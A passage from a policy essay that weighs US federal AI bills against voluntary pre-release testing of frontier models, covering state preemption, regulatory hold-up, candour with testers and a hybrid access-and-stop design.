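| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Check the text | Check the text |
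| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the lab | The commerce secretary | Check the text | Check the text; the sponsors promise due process |

Because all three bills leave room for stricter state laws, a lab that meets federal requirements might still have to meet California's. Each extra authority that can delay a release can ask for something in return. Supporters reasonably reply that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued in a letter to the Senate. Congress could address both concerns by letting states add requirements but making them accept the results of a federal test.

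A law can also bind the government too tightly. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A company whose best product has just been taken off the market will naturally want strict limits on the government's power to block models. Some of those limits would be good protection against hold-up, but others might protect only the company.

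### The case for staying voluntary

Speed is one good reason not to legislate. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary test of two or three weeks before each release, which agencies could start at once under their existing powers. They argued that labs would agree because no company wants to explain why it skipped a federal test before its model helped cause a wave of cyberattacks.

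A law takes longer to write than a voluntary agreement and much longer to change. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support approval before release and think it can survive a constitutional challenge, but they warn that agency rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act gives its regulator 180 days to write the main rules, and a lab may launch several models in that time.

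Governments may also know too little to write good rules yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal legislation and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, such as evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist. This also creates a hold-up problem, because an incomplete statute leaves as much room for pressure as an incomplete contract. If a law requires a model to pass a test that nobody has designed, officials can decide what counts as passing after the lab has finished the model.

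Candour is harder to measure but may matter most. A lab that volunteers a model can let its engineers speak freely to testers about what worries them. If those testers could block the launch, the lab's lawyers would want to approve every answer. The US Federal Aviation Administration had the same problem in the 1970s when it invited pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of telling an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over the reports in 1976 and has collected them ever since.

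These arguments strongly support the way testers work now, but they give weaker support to letting labs decide whether to grant access. The coalition objected in its letter that voluntary openness lets companies choose how much to reveal, and Ball and Frazier's own argument partly supports this objection. They tell labs that cooperating is the best way to keep compulsory rules "off the table", which can persuade labs only while they believe that Congress might act. A lab's cooperation would be most doubtful when a test looked likely to go badly.

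A law could use one system for some powers and the other for the rest. It could start by requiring the largest developers to provide a listed version of each new model for 15 working days, and let them launch after that. This would not require an agreed definition of a safe model. A different office could have the power to stop a launch on a short list of grounds, and a court could review its order within days. Testers could still send that office a serious finding, so engineers would not speak to them quite as freely as pilots do to NASA. But the testers would have no launch approval to trade for better access, and the officials who could stop a launch would gain nothing for themselves from an extra week of testing.

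Even a law requiring access would be difficult for Britain alone. It would give an American lab a legal reason to refuse a request like the White House's in September 2026, but the lab would then have to choose which government to anger. It might release its models in Britain later, or not at all. The British government would have to weigh that risk against the weakness of its voluntary access.
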